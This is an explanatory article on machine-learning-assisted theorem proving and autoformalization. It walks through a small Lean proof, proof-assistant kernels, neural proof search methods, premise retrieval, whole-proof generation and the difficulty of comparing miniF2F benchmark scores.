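# Machine-learning-assisted theorem proving and autoformalization

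## What is a computer-checked proof, and why can a machine learn to write one?

Machine-learning-assisted theorem proving uses trained models, today mostly large language models, to write mathematical proofs that a computer program can check. A related task, autoformalization, is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into the formal languages that such programs read. Both rely on proof assistants, which are programs in which people, and now machines, write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The proof assistant checks that every step follows. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, formerly called Coq.

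A computer can help find a proof or verify an existing one. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues use this distinction in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the standard Lean tutorial, to explain where proof assistants came from. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic, and in 1965 John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that later automatic provers built on. Such provers aim for power and speed, often at some risk to correctness. A proof assistant requires a justification for every step, down to the axioms, and for decades people had to supply most of these justifications.

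Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculation. After years of review, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. In the same month, Hales wrote that autoformalization "has become a practical reality in 2026".

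### A small theorem, line by line

The sum of two even numbers is even. The proof takes one line on paper: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). The definition and the statement below follow Lean's tutorial, with the proof laid out in small steps.

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
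  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  exists w1 + w2
  rw [hw1, hw2]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines "even": a natural number a is even when there is some b with a = 2b. The theorem takes two numbers and two hypotheses, named `h1` and `h2`, and its claim follows the last colon before `:= by`. Everything after `by` is the proof. Each line of the proof is a tactic, a command that transforms the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. During the proof, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each.

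| After this line | Hypotheses | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `h1 : IsEven a`, `h2 : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1` | `hw1 : a = 2 * w1`, `h2 : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2` | `hw1 : a = 2 * w1`, `hw2 : b = 2 * w2` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `exists w1 + w2` | the same | `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
| `rw [hw1, hw2]` | the same | `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
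| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | | none left |

Hypothesis `h1` is that some number doubles to a, and `obtain` names that number `w1` and the equation `hw1`. The line `exists w1 + w2` gives the number that should double to a + b, and this is the only step that requires insight. The tactic `rw` ("rewrite") replaces one side of an equation with the other, and `Nat.mul_add` is the library's name for the rule x(y + z) = xy + xz. Once both sides of the goal are identical, `rw` closes the goal.

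If the author had guessed `exists w1` instead, the same rewriting would lead to `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * w1`, which is false unless `w2` is zero. Lean would stop with an error at the last tactic because there would be no product of that shape to expand.

### Why a statement is a type and a proof is a term

When no goals remain, Lean's kernel must still check the proof term, a single expression that the tactics have built. The `#print` command displays this term.

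Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5 has type `Nat`, and a function that takes a natural number and returns true or false has type `Nat → Bool`. Lean treats statements as types as well, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. *Propositions as Types*, from the Indian Institute of Science, describes applying this function as the logical rule *modus ponens*. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one for each statement. A proof that something exists is also a pair, consisting of the thing itself and a proof that it has the required property.

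Read this way, `even_plus_even` is a function. It takes two numbers, a and b, and two pairs. The first pair is `w1` with a proof that a = 2·`w1`, and the second is `w2` with a proof that b = 2·`w2`. The function returns one pair, `w1 + w2` with a proof that a + b = 2·(`w1 + w2`). Checking the theorem means checking that the function returns a value of its declared type, much as a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

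The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that makes this check, so the guarantee depends on it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, treats three operations as the core: working out the type of an expression, computing with it, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. Tactics, and any AI that proposes them, are outside the kernel. If a buggy tactic or a model produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it.

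A proof may still depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard ones, one picks an element from any non-empty type, one makes two statements equal when each implies the other, and one concerns quotients (the construction that treats related objects as the same). Lean uses a fourth axiom for `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts `sorry` for any goal, with a warning. This helps when planning a long proof, but a finished proof must not contain `sorry` because its axiom "can be used to prove anything", according to Lean's reference manual. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. No command can tell whether the theorem's statement means what its author intended, which is a separate problem with a large literature.

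### Four systems and two libraries

Some proof assistants do not work through types and terms. The comparison below follows *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026).

| System | Logic | What the checker works on | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | Dependent type theory | A proof term, usually built by tactics | Built-in and library tactics, plus outside search tools and agents |
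| Rocq | Calculus of Inductive Constructions | A proof term, usually built by tactics | Tactics, decision procedures, plugins |
| Isabelle/HOL | Classical higher-order logic | Proof commands, which the kernel turns into theorems | Proof methods, plus Sledgehammer |
| Metamath | Whatever system the user declares; the main database uses first-order logic and standard set theory | An explicit list of substitution steps | None in the checker |

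Lean and Rocq are closely related systems in which a type can depend on a value, so "list of length n" is a type. This makes it natural to state modern algebra and geometry in them. Isabelle/HOL has simpler types and a well-known tool called Sledgehammer, which picks library facts that look useful, passes them to external automatic provers, and tries to rebuild any proof they find in Isabelle. Metamath, by contrast, has a tiny checker, and its proofs spell out every step. This explicit format made it an early target for neural provers, although a proof that takes one tactic in Lean may need many Metamath steps.

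A prover also depends on what people have already formalized. Volunteers began Lean's main library, Mathlib, in 2017. According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, in July 2026 it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions by 772 contributors, in well over two million lines. An undated copy of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, presumably older, lists 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors.

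Isabelle's counterpart is the Archive of Formal Proofs, which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004. It is refereed like a journal, and its maintainers keep the entries working with the current release of Isabelle. The archive's *Statistics*, also undated, list 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.4 million lines.

The similar lemma counts measure different things. Mathlib is a single library whose parts build on one another, whereas the Archive collects separate developments, and its most used entry is used by only 26 others. Isabelle's general-purpose mathematics is in a core library outside the Archive, which has about 15 active maintainers, according to slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network on proof systems. Jiang and colleagues left library sizes out of their comparison because there is no standard way to measure them. They also warn that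 when a prover solves more problems in one system than in another, the difference may be due as much to the library and automation as to the model.

### What makes this a good place to learn

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A model that writes proofs in ordinary prose needs a person to check them, which can go badly, as it did for the Kepler referees. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich notes that university students wait perhaps a week for feedback on an exercise sheet, while Lean responds at once. A model in training gets the same immediate feedback. It can try `exists w1`, get an error, and try `exists w1 + w2`, without human help and as many times as computing time allows.

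A prover can make a very large number of attempts at a single problem. Jiang and colleagues list one configuration of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Lean prover from 2024, that used 32 search runs of 6,400 generations each, or about 205,000 generations per problem. No human marker could read that many, and none needs to, because one accepted proof is enough. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a clumsy proof by a machine establishes a theorem as firmly as an elegant one.

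When the checker rejects a proof, it usually shows where the attempt first went wrong, but not how close the rest came to a proof. On a hard theorem, a model early in training may fail every time and have nothing to learn from.

Existing human proofs help with that. The table of proof states above is a small training set, because each row holds a state and the next row begins with the tactic that a person chose there. The environments CoqGym (for Rocq), LISA (for Isabelle) and LeanDojo (for Lean) extract such records from whole libraries by replaying human proofs and recording the state before each step together with the action taken. They also let a program take its own steps, returning the new state or an error message after each one. In Rocq and Lean the action is typically a tactic, while in Isabelle it is a command in the proof language that often states an intermediate fact in full.

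LeanDojo also records which premises each proof uses and which were accessible, meaning earlier results that the proof could legitimately cite. For `even_plus_even`, the key premise is `Nat.mul_add`. Choosing it from a library of more than 280,000 theorems is called premise selection, and LeanDojo includes a prover, ReProver, that does this with a learned search engine. The choice must be limited to accessible premises, because otherwise a model could prove a theorem by citing the theorem itself or a later result that depends on it.

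Checking one short proof in these environments takes little compute, but a search makes thousands of checks, and each may require loading the library and executing the tactics before the kernel can check anything. Developers therefore limit how long a search can run. In Jiang and colleagues' tables, for example, Alchemy had a limit of ten minutes and COPRA had a limit of twenty. The survey recommends that researchers report checker calls and elapsed time along with success rates, since a prover can look better merely because it ran for longer.

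A proof written for one version of Lean may not work in a later one. Lean 3 proofs do not run in Lean 4, and the Mathlib community finished moving its library to Lean 4 in July 2023, according to the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Lean 4.0 came out officially that September and Lean 4.32 in July 2026, roughly one numbered release a month. A release can break a proof by renaming a lemma or changing what a tactic does, so projects pin an exact version. A model trained on last year's Mathlib may cite lemmas that have since moved.

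### Three different tasks

Headlines about AI and formal proof run together three jobs that differ in difficulty and in how they fail.

The first is proving a given formal statement. Somebody has already written the theorem line of `even_plus_even`, and the system must supply what comes after `by`. Any proof that the kernel accepts is a complete solution.

Translating a statement means turning the English sentence "the sum of two even numbers is even" into the definition and the theorem line. The kernel does little to catch mistakes in this step. If a translator let a and b range over the real numbers instead of the natural numbers, every number would count as even, since each is twice its own half. Lean would still accept the theorem, but it would no longer be about parity.

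Translating a proof means rebuilding a written argument formally, lemma by lemma, which usually involves translating many statements as well. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The model followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so the achievement was in translating known mathematics, as The Indian Express pointed out. A system can also produce a valid formal proof without faithfully translating the written one. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but a preprint has argued that the formal proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper.

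Authors use the term "autoformalization" differently. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses "proof autoformalization" for the search for any proof of a fixed statement, even when there is no written proof to translate. Jiang and colleagues call that task proof generation, and use "autoformalization" only for translating informal mathematics into a formal language.

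## How does a learned model guide the search for a proof, step by step?

Because checking takes little computation, a program could in principle try every sequence of steps until the kernel accepted one. But with ten plausible steps at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe this combinatorial explosion as the bottleneck for most symbolic provers. A learned model helps by putting the promising steps first.

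### Hammers, and what learning added to them

Before language models, much of the automation in proof assistants came from hammers, tools that hand a goal to outside automatic provers. The original was Isabelle's Sledgehammer. It sends several hundred library facts at a time to provers such as E, Vampire and Z3, which by default get up to 30 seconds. When one finds a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds the argument from the facts that proof used. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Thor* that the outside provers in effect serve as premise selectors.

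One example is the proof that √2 is irrational. A person writes the outline: suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms, then 2b² = a², then a is even, and so on. At each "then", the person calls Sledgehammer to prove that step. For "a is even", Sledgehammer found a proof with Z3 from two library facts, `even_power` and `oddE`.

A learned model can make two of the choices in this process. One is which facts to send to the provers. The traditional filter, MePo, uses fixed rules that roughly count the symbols a fact shares with the goal. In the 2000s, Josef Urban's MaLARea replaced the fixed rules with a loop that runs the provers, learns from the proofs they find which facts tend to help with which symbols, and runs the provers again. DeepMath later trained neural networks to predict whether a given fact would help prove a given conjecture, and FormulaNet improved on its results with networks that represent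 formulas as graphs. Polu and Sutskever (2020) recount this history in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*.

The other choice arises inside the automatic prover. E keeps a pool of clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or that", and includes the negation of the goal among them. It repeatedly picks a clause and derives what follows from it and the clauses already processed, until it reaches a contradiction. A poor choice fills the pool with irrelevant consequences. Loos and colleagues used networks like DeepMath's to rank the waiting clauses, which Polu and Sutskever say significantly improved results on Mizar, another large formal library. ENIGMA, by Jan Jakubův and Urban, trained a fast classifier on E's past searches, using the clauses that ended up in a proof as positive examples.

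Other researchers trained models to choose tactics inside the proof assistant. TacticToe, for the HOL4 system, ranked tactics by hand-designed features and explored them with a non-neural tree search. DeepHOL, the prover released with the HOList environment for HOL Light, used a neural classifier to choose from a restricted set of tactics and arguments, and searched breadth first. ASTactic, released with CoqGym, generated each tactic as a small program by building its syntax tree piece by piece.

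A classifier can only choose from a given list of options, but some proof steps need an expression that isn't on the list. Polu and Sutskever give the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath. The natural step is transitivity, which proves two things equal by showing that both equal some third thing. The prover must then supply the third thing, here 4 + 1, which doesn't appear in the goal. A language model can write it because it generates text.

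### A language model proposes, and a search decides

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, was a transformer trained on goals paired with the proof step a person took at each one. At test time, the model samples 32 candidate steps for a goal. The checker applies each step and discards those that fail, and each successful step adds its new goals to a tree. The search then picks one open goal from anywhere in the tree and repeats the process. According to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), most search-based neural provers adopted this design.

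GPT-f's rule for picking the next goal is best-first search by cumulative log-probability. If tactics t₁, …, tₖ lead from the starting state s₀ to the state sₖ, then

score(sₖ) = log p(t₁ | s₀) + log p(t₂ | s₁) + … + log p(tₖ | sₖ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a tactic in a given state. Each logarithm is zero or negative, and the search expands the waiting state whose score is closest to zero. That is the state the model would most probably reach if it simply wrote tactics one after another.

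After the two `obtain` lines in `even_plus_even` have run, the context contains `hw1 : a = 2 * w1` and `hw2 : b = 2 * w2`. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model ranks `exists w1` first, which supplies the wrong witness.

| Expansion | Goal of the expanded state | Score | Result of the proposed tactics | States waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `IsEven (a + b)` | 0 | `exists w1` (0.6) gives A; `exists w1 + w2` (0.3) gives B | A −0.51, B −1.20 |
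| 2 | A: `a + b = 2 * w1` | −0.51 | `rw [hw1, hw2]` (0.7) gives A′ | A′ −0.87, B −1.20 |
| 3 | A′: `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * w1` | −0.87 | `rw [Nat.mul_add]` (0.6) fails; `rw [Nat.add_comm]` (0.3) gives A″ | B −1.20, A″ −2.07 |
| 4 | B: `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` | −1.20 | `rw [hw1, hw2]` (0.8) gives B′ | B′ −1.43, A″ −2.07 |
| 5 | B′: `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` | −1.43 | `rw [Nat.mul_add]` (0.7) closes the goal | proof found |

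A program that always followed the most likely tactic would have been stuck at A′. The search recovered because B was still in the queue, and the detour took two of the five expansions.

Lean gives no error to show that the equation in A′ is false, and it will keep rearranging it as long as the model proposes rearrangements. The search left this branch only because the model gave `rw [Nat.add_comm]` a probability of 0.3. If the model had proposed a series of different rearrangements at 0.9 each, the search would have expanded three more states on the false branch before turning to B. Provers also discard steps that lead back to a state already on the current path, since rearranging an equation twice can restore the original.

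GPT-f proved 56.22% of about a thousand held-out Metamath theorems, against 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, the best earlier system. Polu and Sutskever credit part of the difference to a larger model and more computing at test time. Training on web text, code and mathematical writing before Metamath also helped. Their 700-million-parameter model proved 42.56% of the validation theorems with this earlier training and 31.58% without it. The Metamath community added 23 of GPT-f's proofs to its main library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

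Lean had less training data than Metamath, even in 2022. That year, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, by Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, reported extracting only about 144,000 pairs of a goal and a tactic from Mathlib, against a million for Metamath. Proof-artifact co-training (PACT), from 2021, eased the shortage by also training the model on material that Lean stores about finished proofs, such as their proof terms. With best-first search and eight attempts per problem, the PACT model solved 29.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems in several formal languages, according to the 2026 survey by Jiang and colleagues.

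### Two repairs to the score

Cumulative log-probability penalizes long proofs because every step, even a good one, adds a negative number to the score. A correct path of ten steps, each with probability 0.7, scores 10 × log 0.7 = −3.57. A single first step with probability 0.05 scores −3.00, so the search will try that poor step before it finishes the good path. Polu and Sutskever noticed that their search tended to spread out near the root for this reason.

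BFS-Prover, a Lean system from February 2025, corrects the bias by dividing the score by a power of the path's length, Lᵅ. Setting α = 0 leaves the score unchanged, while α = 1 makes it an average per step, which puts the ten-step path, at −0.36, well ahead of the bad guess. In the survey's table, BFS-Prover solved 72.95% of the miniF2F test problems. That figure counts every problem solved at any of α = 0, 0.5 or 1, and one fixed setting solved 70.83% on average.

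Length normalization still relies on how likely the model finds the path so far, and a likely path can lead nowhere. A learned critic, also called a value function, estimates from the state itself whether a proof can be completed. In the example, a critic that recognised `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * w1` as unprovable would have saved an expansion. Polu and Sutskever trained a critic by running searches on known theorems and labelling each goal by whether the search had proved it. After two rounds of retraining, their 700-million-parameter model proved 47.21% of the validation theorems with the critic. Retraining on the same kind of newly found proofs without a critic gave 43.15%.

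HyperTree Proof Search, by Lample and colleagues at Meta, uses the critic differently. Many tactics split a goal into several subgoals that must all be proved. Induction, for instance, leaves a base case and an induction step. Best-first search can use up its limited computation on one subgoal while another is impossible to prove, or jump between unrelated partial proofs. HyperTree Proof Search instead chooses a tactic for the root goal, then one for every subgoal that tactic creates, and so on down, until it has a partial proof whose unfinished branches all end in unexplored states. It then expands all of those states at once.

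It then passes values back up to the root. A solved goal has value 1, and a goal where every proposed tactic failed has value 0. The critic estimates the chance of proving any other unfinished goal. A parent's value is the product of its children's values, assuming for simplicity that their chances are independent. Suppose a tactic splits the root into two subgoals. The first splits again, into one part that is already solved and one the critic rates at 0.1. The second leads to a goal the critic rates at 0.5. The root's value on this pass is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

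For each tactic t at a goal g, the program keeps the number of visits N(g, t) and the average value Q(g, t) of those visits. Next time it chooses the tactic with the largest

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(total visits to g) / (1 + N(g, t))

where P is the model's own probability for the tactic and c is a constant. This is a simplified form of a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, without the adjustment for searches that run in parallel. Say that `exists w1` has probability 0.6, four visits and an average value of 0.05, while `exists w1 + w2` has probability 0.3, one visit and a value of 0.4. With c = 1 the two tactics come to 0.32 and 0.74, so the search moves to the right witness although the model still thinks it half as likely. As visits accumulate, the evidence from the search outweighs the model's first opinion.

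With 32 attempts per theorem, the Meta prover proved 61.2% of the held-out Metamath test theorems before training on its own searches and 72.4% afterwards. GPT-f had reached 56.2%. The 82.6% in the paper's abstract is for validation theorems that the prover had attempted during training, and it counts a theorem as proved if any attempt ever succeeded. On the miniF2F test problems, which it had not attempted during training, the prover solved 41.0% with 64 attempts, against 36.6% for a Lean successor of GPT-f.

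Lample and colleagues also trained versions without the critic. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on Metamath's test theorems and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of trigonometric and similar identities. A critic trained on cruder labels, 1 for every goal the search had solved and 0 for the rest, reached only 63.1% on the identities, which was worse than having no critic. Many of the goals labelled 0 were provable, but the search had run out of time on them.

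Later provers kept the critic but changed what it estimates. According to *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026), InternLM2.5-StepProver, a Lean prover from October 2024, uses a critic to steer its search toward subproblems it can probably solve. The prover also uses the critic to choose which problems to train on. It has seven billion parameters, compared with the half billion typical of provers in 2022, and solved 65.9% of the miniF2F test problems.

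Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a critic that estimates how many more tactics a state needs. When a tactic leaves several subgoals, the critic takes the estimate for the hardest one instead of multiplying probabilities. Their prover, Reaper-1, with only 1.7 billion parameters, solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (79.9%). Without the critic it solved 193, and its proofs were about one step longer on average. The critic helped much more in Meta's experiments, but there Lample and colleagues trained a separate prover without one, whereas Wang and colleagues disabled theirs only at test time, after several rounds of training with it.

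A strong model also needs less search. Reaper-1 solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per search (a simulation is one pass down the tree and back), and only seven more with sixteen times as many. Wang and colleagues compared versions from before and after expert iteration, the rounds of training on successful searches, using problems that all the versions solved. The average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the typical step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Some of the shortening therefore came from packing several operations into one step, which the training rewarded because it counted steps and not computing time. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad prover, uses the same combination of policy, critic and tree search at a much larger scale.

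### Finding the right lemma

Even a good search fails if the model does not propose the lemma that the proof needs. Jiang, Li and colleagues found that, in Isabelle, the steps their language model proposed advanced the proof 28.2% of the time when they cited no library facts, but only 1.9% of the time when they cited some. The model could not memorise the more than 200,000 theorems in the Archive of Formal Proofs, and even a list of 300 candidate facts with their definitions was too long for it to read at once.

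Thor leaves steps that depend on citing the right facts to Sledgehammer. Its developers ran Sledgehammer on every proof state in the training data, and wherever it succeeded they replaced the human step with a marker for calling it. The model thus learned when to call Sledgehammer without having to learn which facts to cite. On 3,000 held-out theorems from the Archive, Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7% and the language model alone proved 39.0%. At least one of the two proved 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, including 8.2% that neither had proved alone. Presumably the model supplies the first few steps, which Sledgehammer cannot invent, and Sledgehammer proves the smaller goals that remain. On miniF2F, Thor solved 29.9% of problems with one attempt each, compared with 29.6% for a prover trained by expert iteration, which took far more computing.

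Lean had no equally mature hammer. ReProver, LeanDojo's 2023 prover for Lean, finds lemmas with a trained encoder. The encoder turns the current proof state and every accessible premise into lists of numbers, so that a state lies near the premises that helped in similar states. The nearest premises are added to the model's input along with the state. With 299 million parameters and one attempt per problem, ReProver solved 26.5% of the miniF2F test set. However, miniF2F is a poor test of retrieval, because competition problems probably depend less on library lemmas than Mathlib's theorems do.

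Recent experiments suggest that on this benchmark the choice of retrieval method matters, but less than the strength of the model. Reaper-1 normally gets eight premises for each state from a neural retriever with eight billion parameters, several times the size of the prover. Wang and colleagues replaced this retriever with rule-based selectors that come with Lean, without retraining the prover. The prover solved 195 problems with the neural retriever, 185 with SineQuoNon, which follows a method from 2011, and 165 with MePo.

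Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, gave five models extra context in the form of Mathlib entries, a graph of related theorems, or both. The models wrote complete proofs and revised them after errors. No form of context raised any model's solve rate on miniF2F by more than three points, while specialised training on Lean proofs added 33 to 38 points. The library search matched names rather than learned meanings, so a better retriever might have helped more. The models solved different problems with different kinds of context. Choosing the best kind for each problem in hindsight would have solved 6% to 58% more problems than using no context, although some of that gain would come from having four runs at each problem instead of one.

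### Why the published scores are hard to compare

More search nearly always solves more problems. GPT-f proved 42.90% of the Metamath validation theorems with two attempts each and 56.50% with 32, with no change to the model. Each group also counts its search budget in its own units. These are the published figures for miniF2F's 244 test problems:

| System | Solved | Budget per problem, as published |
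|---|---|---|
| PACT | 29.2% | 8 attempts |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 attempts |
| Thor (in Isabelle) | 29.9% | 1 attempt, at most 300 model queries and 500 seconds |
| ReProver | 26.5% | 1 attempt |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65.9% | 256 passes × 32 states × 600 expansions |
| HunyuanProver | 68.4% | 600 passes × beam of 8 × 400 iterations |
| BFS-Prover | 72.95% | union over three search settings |
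| Reaper-1 | 79.9% | 32 attempts × 8,192 simulations |

These units can't be converted into one another. In its final test, GPT-f could sample up to 32 attempts × 256 expansions × 32 tactics, or 262,144 tactics per theorem. Reaper-1's budget was 32 × 8,192 simulations, which is also 262,144. But a GPT-f tactic is a single Metamath substitution, while a Reaper-1 simulation can request six new Lean tactics, each of which may run an automatic solver for up to ten seconds.

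Even papers that compare provers report different search budgets for the same prover. Wang and colleagues attribute HunyuanProver's 68.4% to 8 attempts, while the survey by Jiang and colleagues lists 600 passes. For InternLM2.5-StepProver, Wang and colleagues report 63.8% at 32 attempts, two percentage points below the survey's figure for 256 passes.

Hardware time would be a fairer unit, though chips differ too. Wang and colleagues report that the full miniF2F test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs, or roughly 24 GPU-minutes per problem, plus 800 CPU cores to run Lean. Few papers give enough detail to calculate this.

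The most common label, "pass@32", means that at least one of 32 tries succeeded. It is also the most misleading label when a table mixes methods, because a try differs between them. For a prover that writes out a whole proof at once, such as Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a try is one written proof, and this model solved 84.6% at pass@32. For Reaper-1, a try is a search of up to 8,192 simulations. We can't tell from these counts which model did more work, because a whole proof may come after pages of written reasoning and a tactic is usually one line.

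## Why did provers move from single steps to whole proofs, sketches and agents?

Stepwise provers call the model again after every tactic. This was practical in 2022 because the models were small, but with a model ten or a hundred times larger, hundreds of calls per theorem take too much compute. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) therefore used a large model to write the entire Isabelle proof in one pass and checked it only at the end.

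### Whole proofs, and what the model can't see

Baldur is a version of Minerva, a language model that Google trained on mathematical text, trained further on theorems paired with their complete human proofs. One test theorem states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum over a set gives the same result as applying f to each term and adding the results. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite ones. Baldur's two-line proof uses an induction rule that covers both cases at once. Sledgehammer can't find this proof by default because it doesn't do induction.

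Writing whole proofs also makes sampling faster, because the model and the proof assistant don't have to take turns. First and Ringer estimate that 64 complete proofs took about 35 seconds on eight cores of Google's TPU chips, while a stepwise search on one theorem took 216 seconds on the same hardware. The stepwise prover solved 39.0% of its test theorems from Isabelle's libraries. Baldur solved 40.7% with 64 attempts per theorem, and 47.5% when it could also read the lines just before the theorem in the source file. In three of the five such successes that First and Ringer inspected, Baldur had adapted a proof from those lines. Baldur's models were also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that whole proofs beat single steps at equal model size. Thor, which can call Sledgehammer, solved more, at 57.0%. Between them, Baldur and Thor proved 65.7%.

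The drawback of writing a whole proof at once is that the model never sees the intermediate goals. In `even_plus_even`, a stepwise prover sees the goal `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` before it proposes `rw [Nat.mul_add]`, while a whole-proof model has to predict that goal. If it gets each step right with probability 0.9, a proof of twenty steps succeeds only 12% of the time, and a mistake at step three wastes the seventeen steps after it. Isabelle proofs reduce the problem because they often state intermediate facts in full, whereas tactic proofs in Lean usually don't.

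Later whole-proof models work out the argument in prose before they write any Lean. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested their largest model on miniF2F with and without this step. It solved 88.9% of the test problems when it reasoned first and 78.3% when it wrote the proof directly, with 8,192 attempts in both cases. Reasoning first lengthened the average attempt from 762 tokens (word fragments) to 6,752.

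Error messages supply some of the missing information. In one failed attempt at the theorem about f, Baldur started a plain induction, and Isabelle returned an error because it could not determine which induction rule to use. First and Ringer trained a second model to read the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and to write a new proof. One attempt followed by two repairs proved 26.2% of the theorems, while three fresh attempts proved 25.4%. A repair model that did not see the error message was no better than fresh sampling with the same inference compute. The gain is small, but few experiments in this field compare methods at equal inference compute.

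### Where a pass@N score comes from

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance per attempt | N = 32 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 64.1% | over 99.9% |
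| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 55.9% |

A benchmark score is the average of this quantity over problems with very different values of p. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest model solved 61.9% of miniF2F at pass@1, 82.4% at pass@32, 86.6% at pass@1024 and 88.9% at pass@8192. If every problem had p = 0.619, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but the model solved the easy problems almost immediately and used the extra attempts on problems it rarely gets right. Going from 1,024 attempts to 8,192 added about six problems out of 244. At the average length above, 8,192 attempts at one problem use about 55 million tokens.

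### Draft, sketch, and prove

A whole-proof model has to get both the plan and every detail right. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) separated the two jobs. Its method starts with an informal proof, translates it into a formal outline with gaps, and uses an automatic prover to fill the gaps. One problem it solved, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n.

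For the draft, Minerva wrote a short informal proof. The fraction is in lowest terms if the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is 1. Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder:

- 21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
- 14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

Since gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1, the original gcd is also 1.

For the sketch, OpenAI's Codex model received a few examples of informal proofs paired with formal outlines, and then this draft. It produced an Isabelle outline that follows the draft line by line. With simplified notation and new labels, it looks like this:

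```isabelle
theorem fixes n :: nat
  shows "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"
proof -
  have s1: "21*n + 4 = (14*n + 3) + (7*n + 1)"   <gap 1>
  have s2: "14*n + 3 = 2*(7*n + 1) + 1"          <gap 2>
  have s3: "gcd (7*n + 1) 1 = 1"                 <gap 3>
  have s4: "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"       <gap 4>
  show ?thesis                                   <gap 5>
qed
```

Each `have` states an intermediate fact, and `?thesis` stands for the theorem's claim. The automatic prover then tried eleven standard tactics on each gap, and Sledgehammer if they all failed.

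| Gap | What remained to prove | What closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Two identities of ordinary algebra | The tactic `auto` |
| 3 | The gcd of any number and 1 is 1 | `auto` |
| 4 | The equations imply the claim about the original numbers | Z3, with the equations and eleven library facts |
| 5 | Line `s4` is the theorem | The tactic `blast` |

The actual mathematics is in gap 4, where the draft's "since" skips the rule that subtracting a multiple of one number from the other leaves their gcd unchanged. Sledgehammer was able to find that rule in the library because the sketch had reduced the problem far enough.

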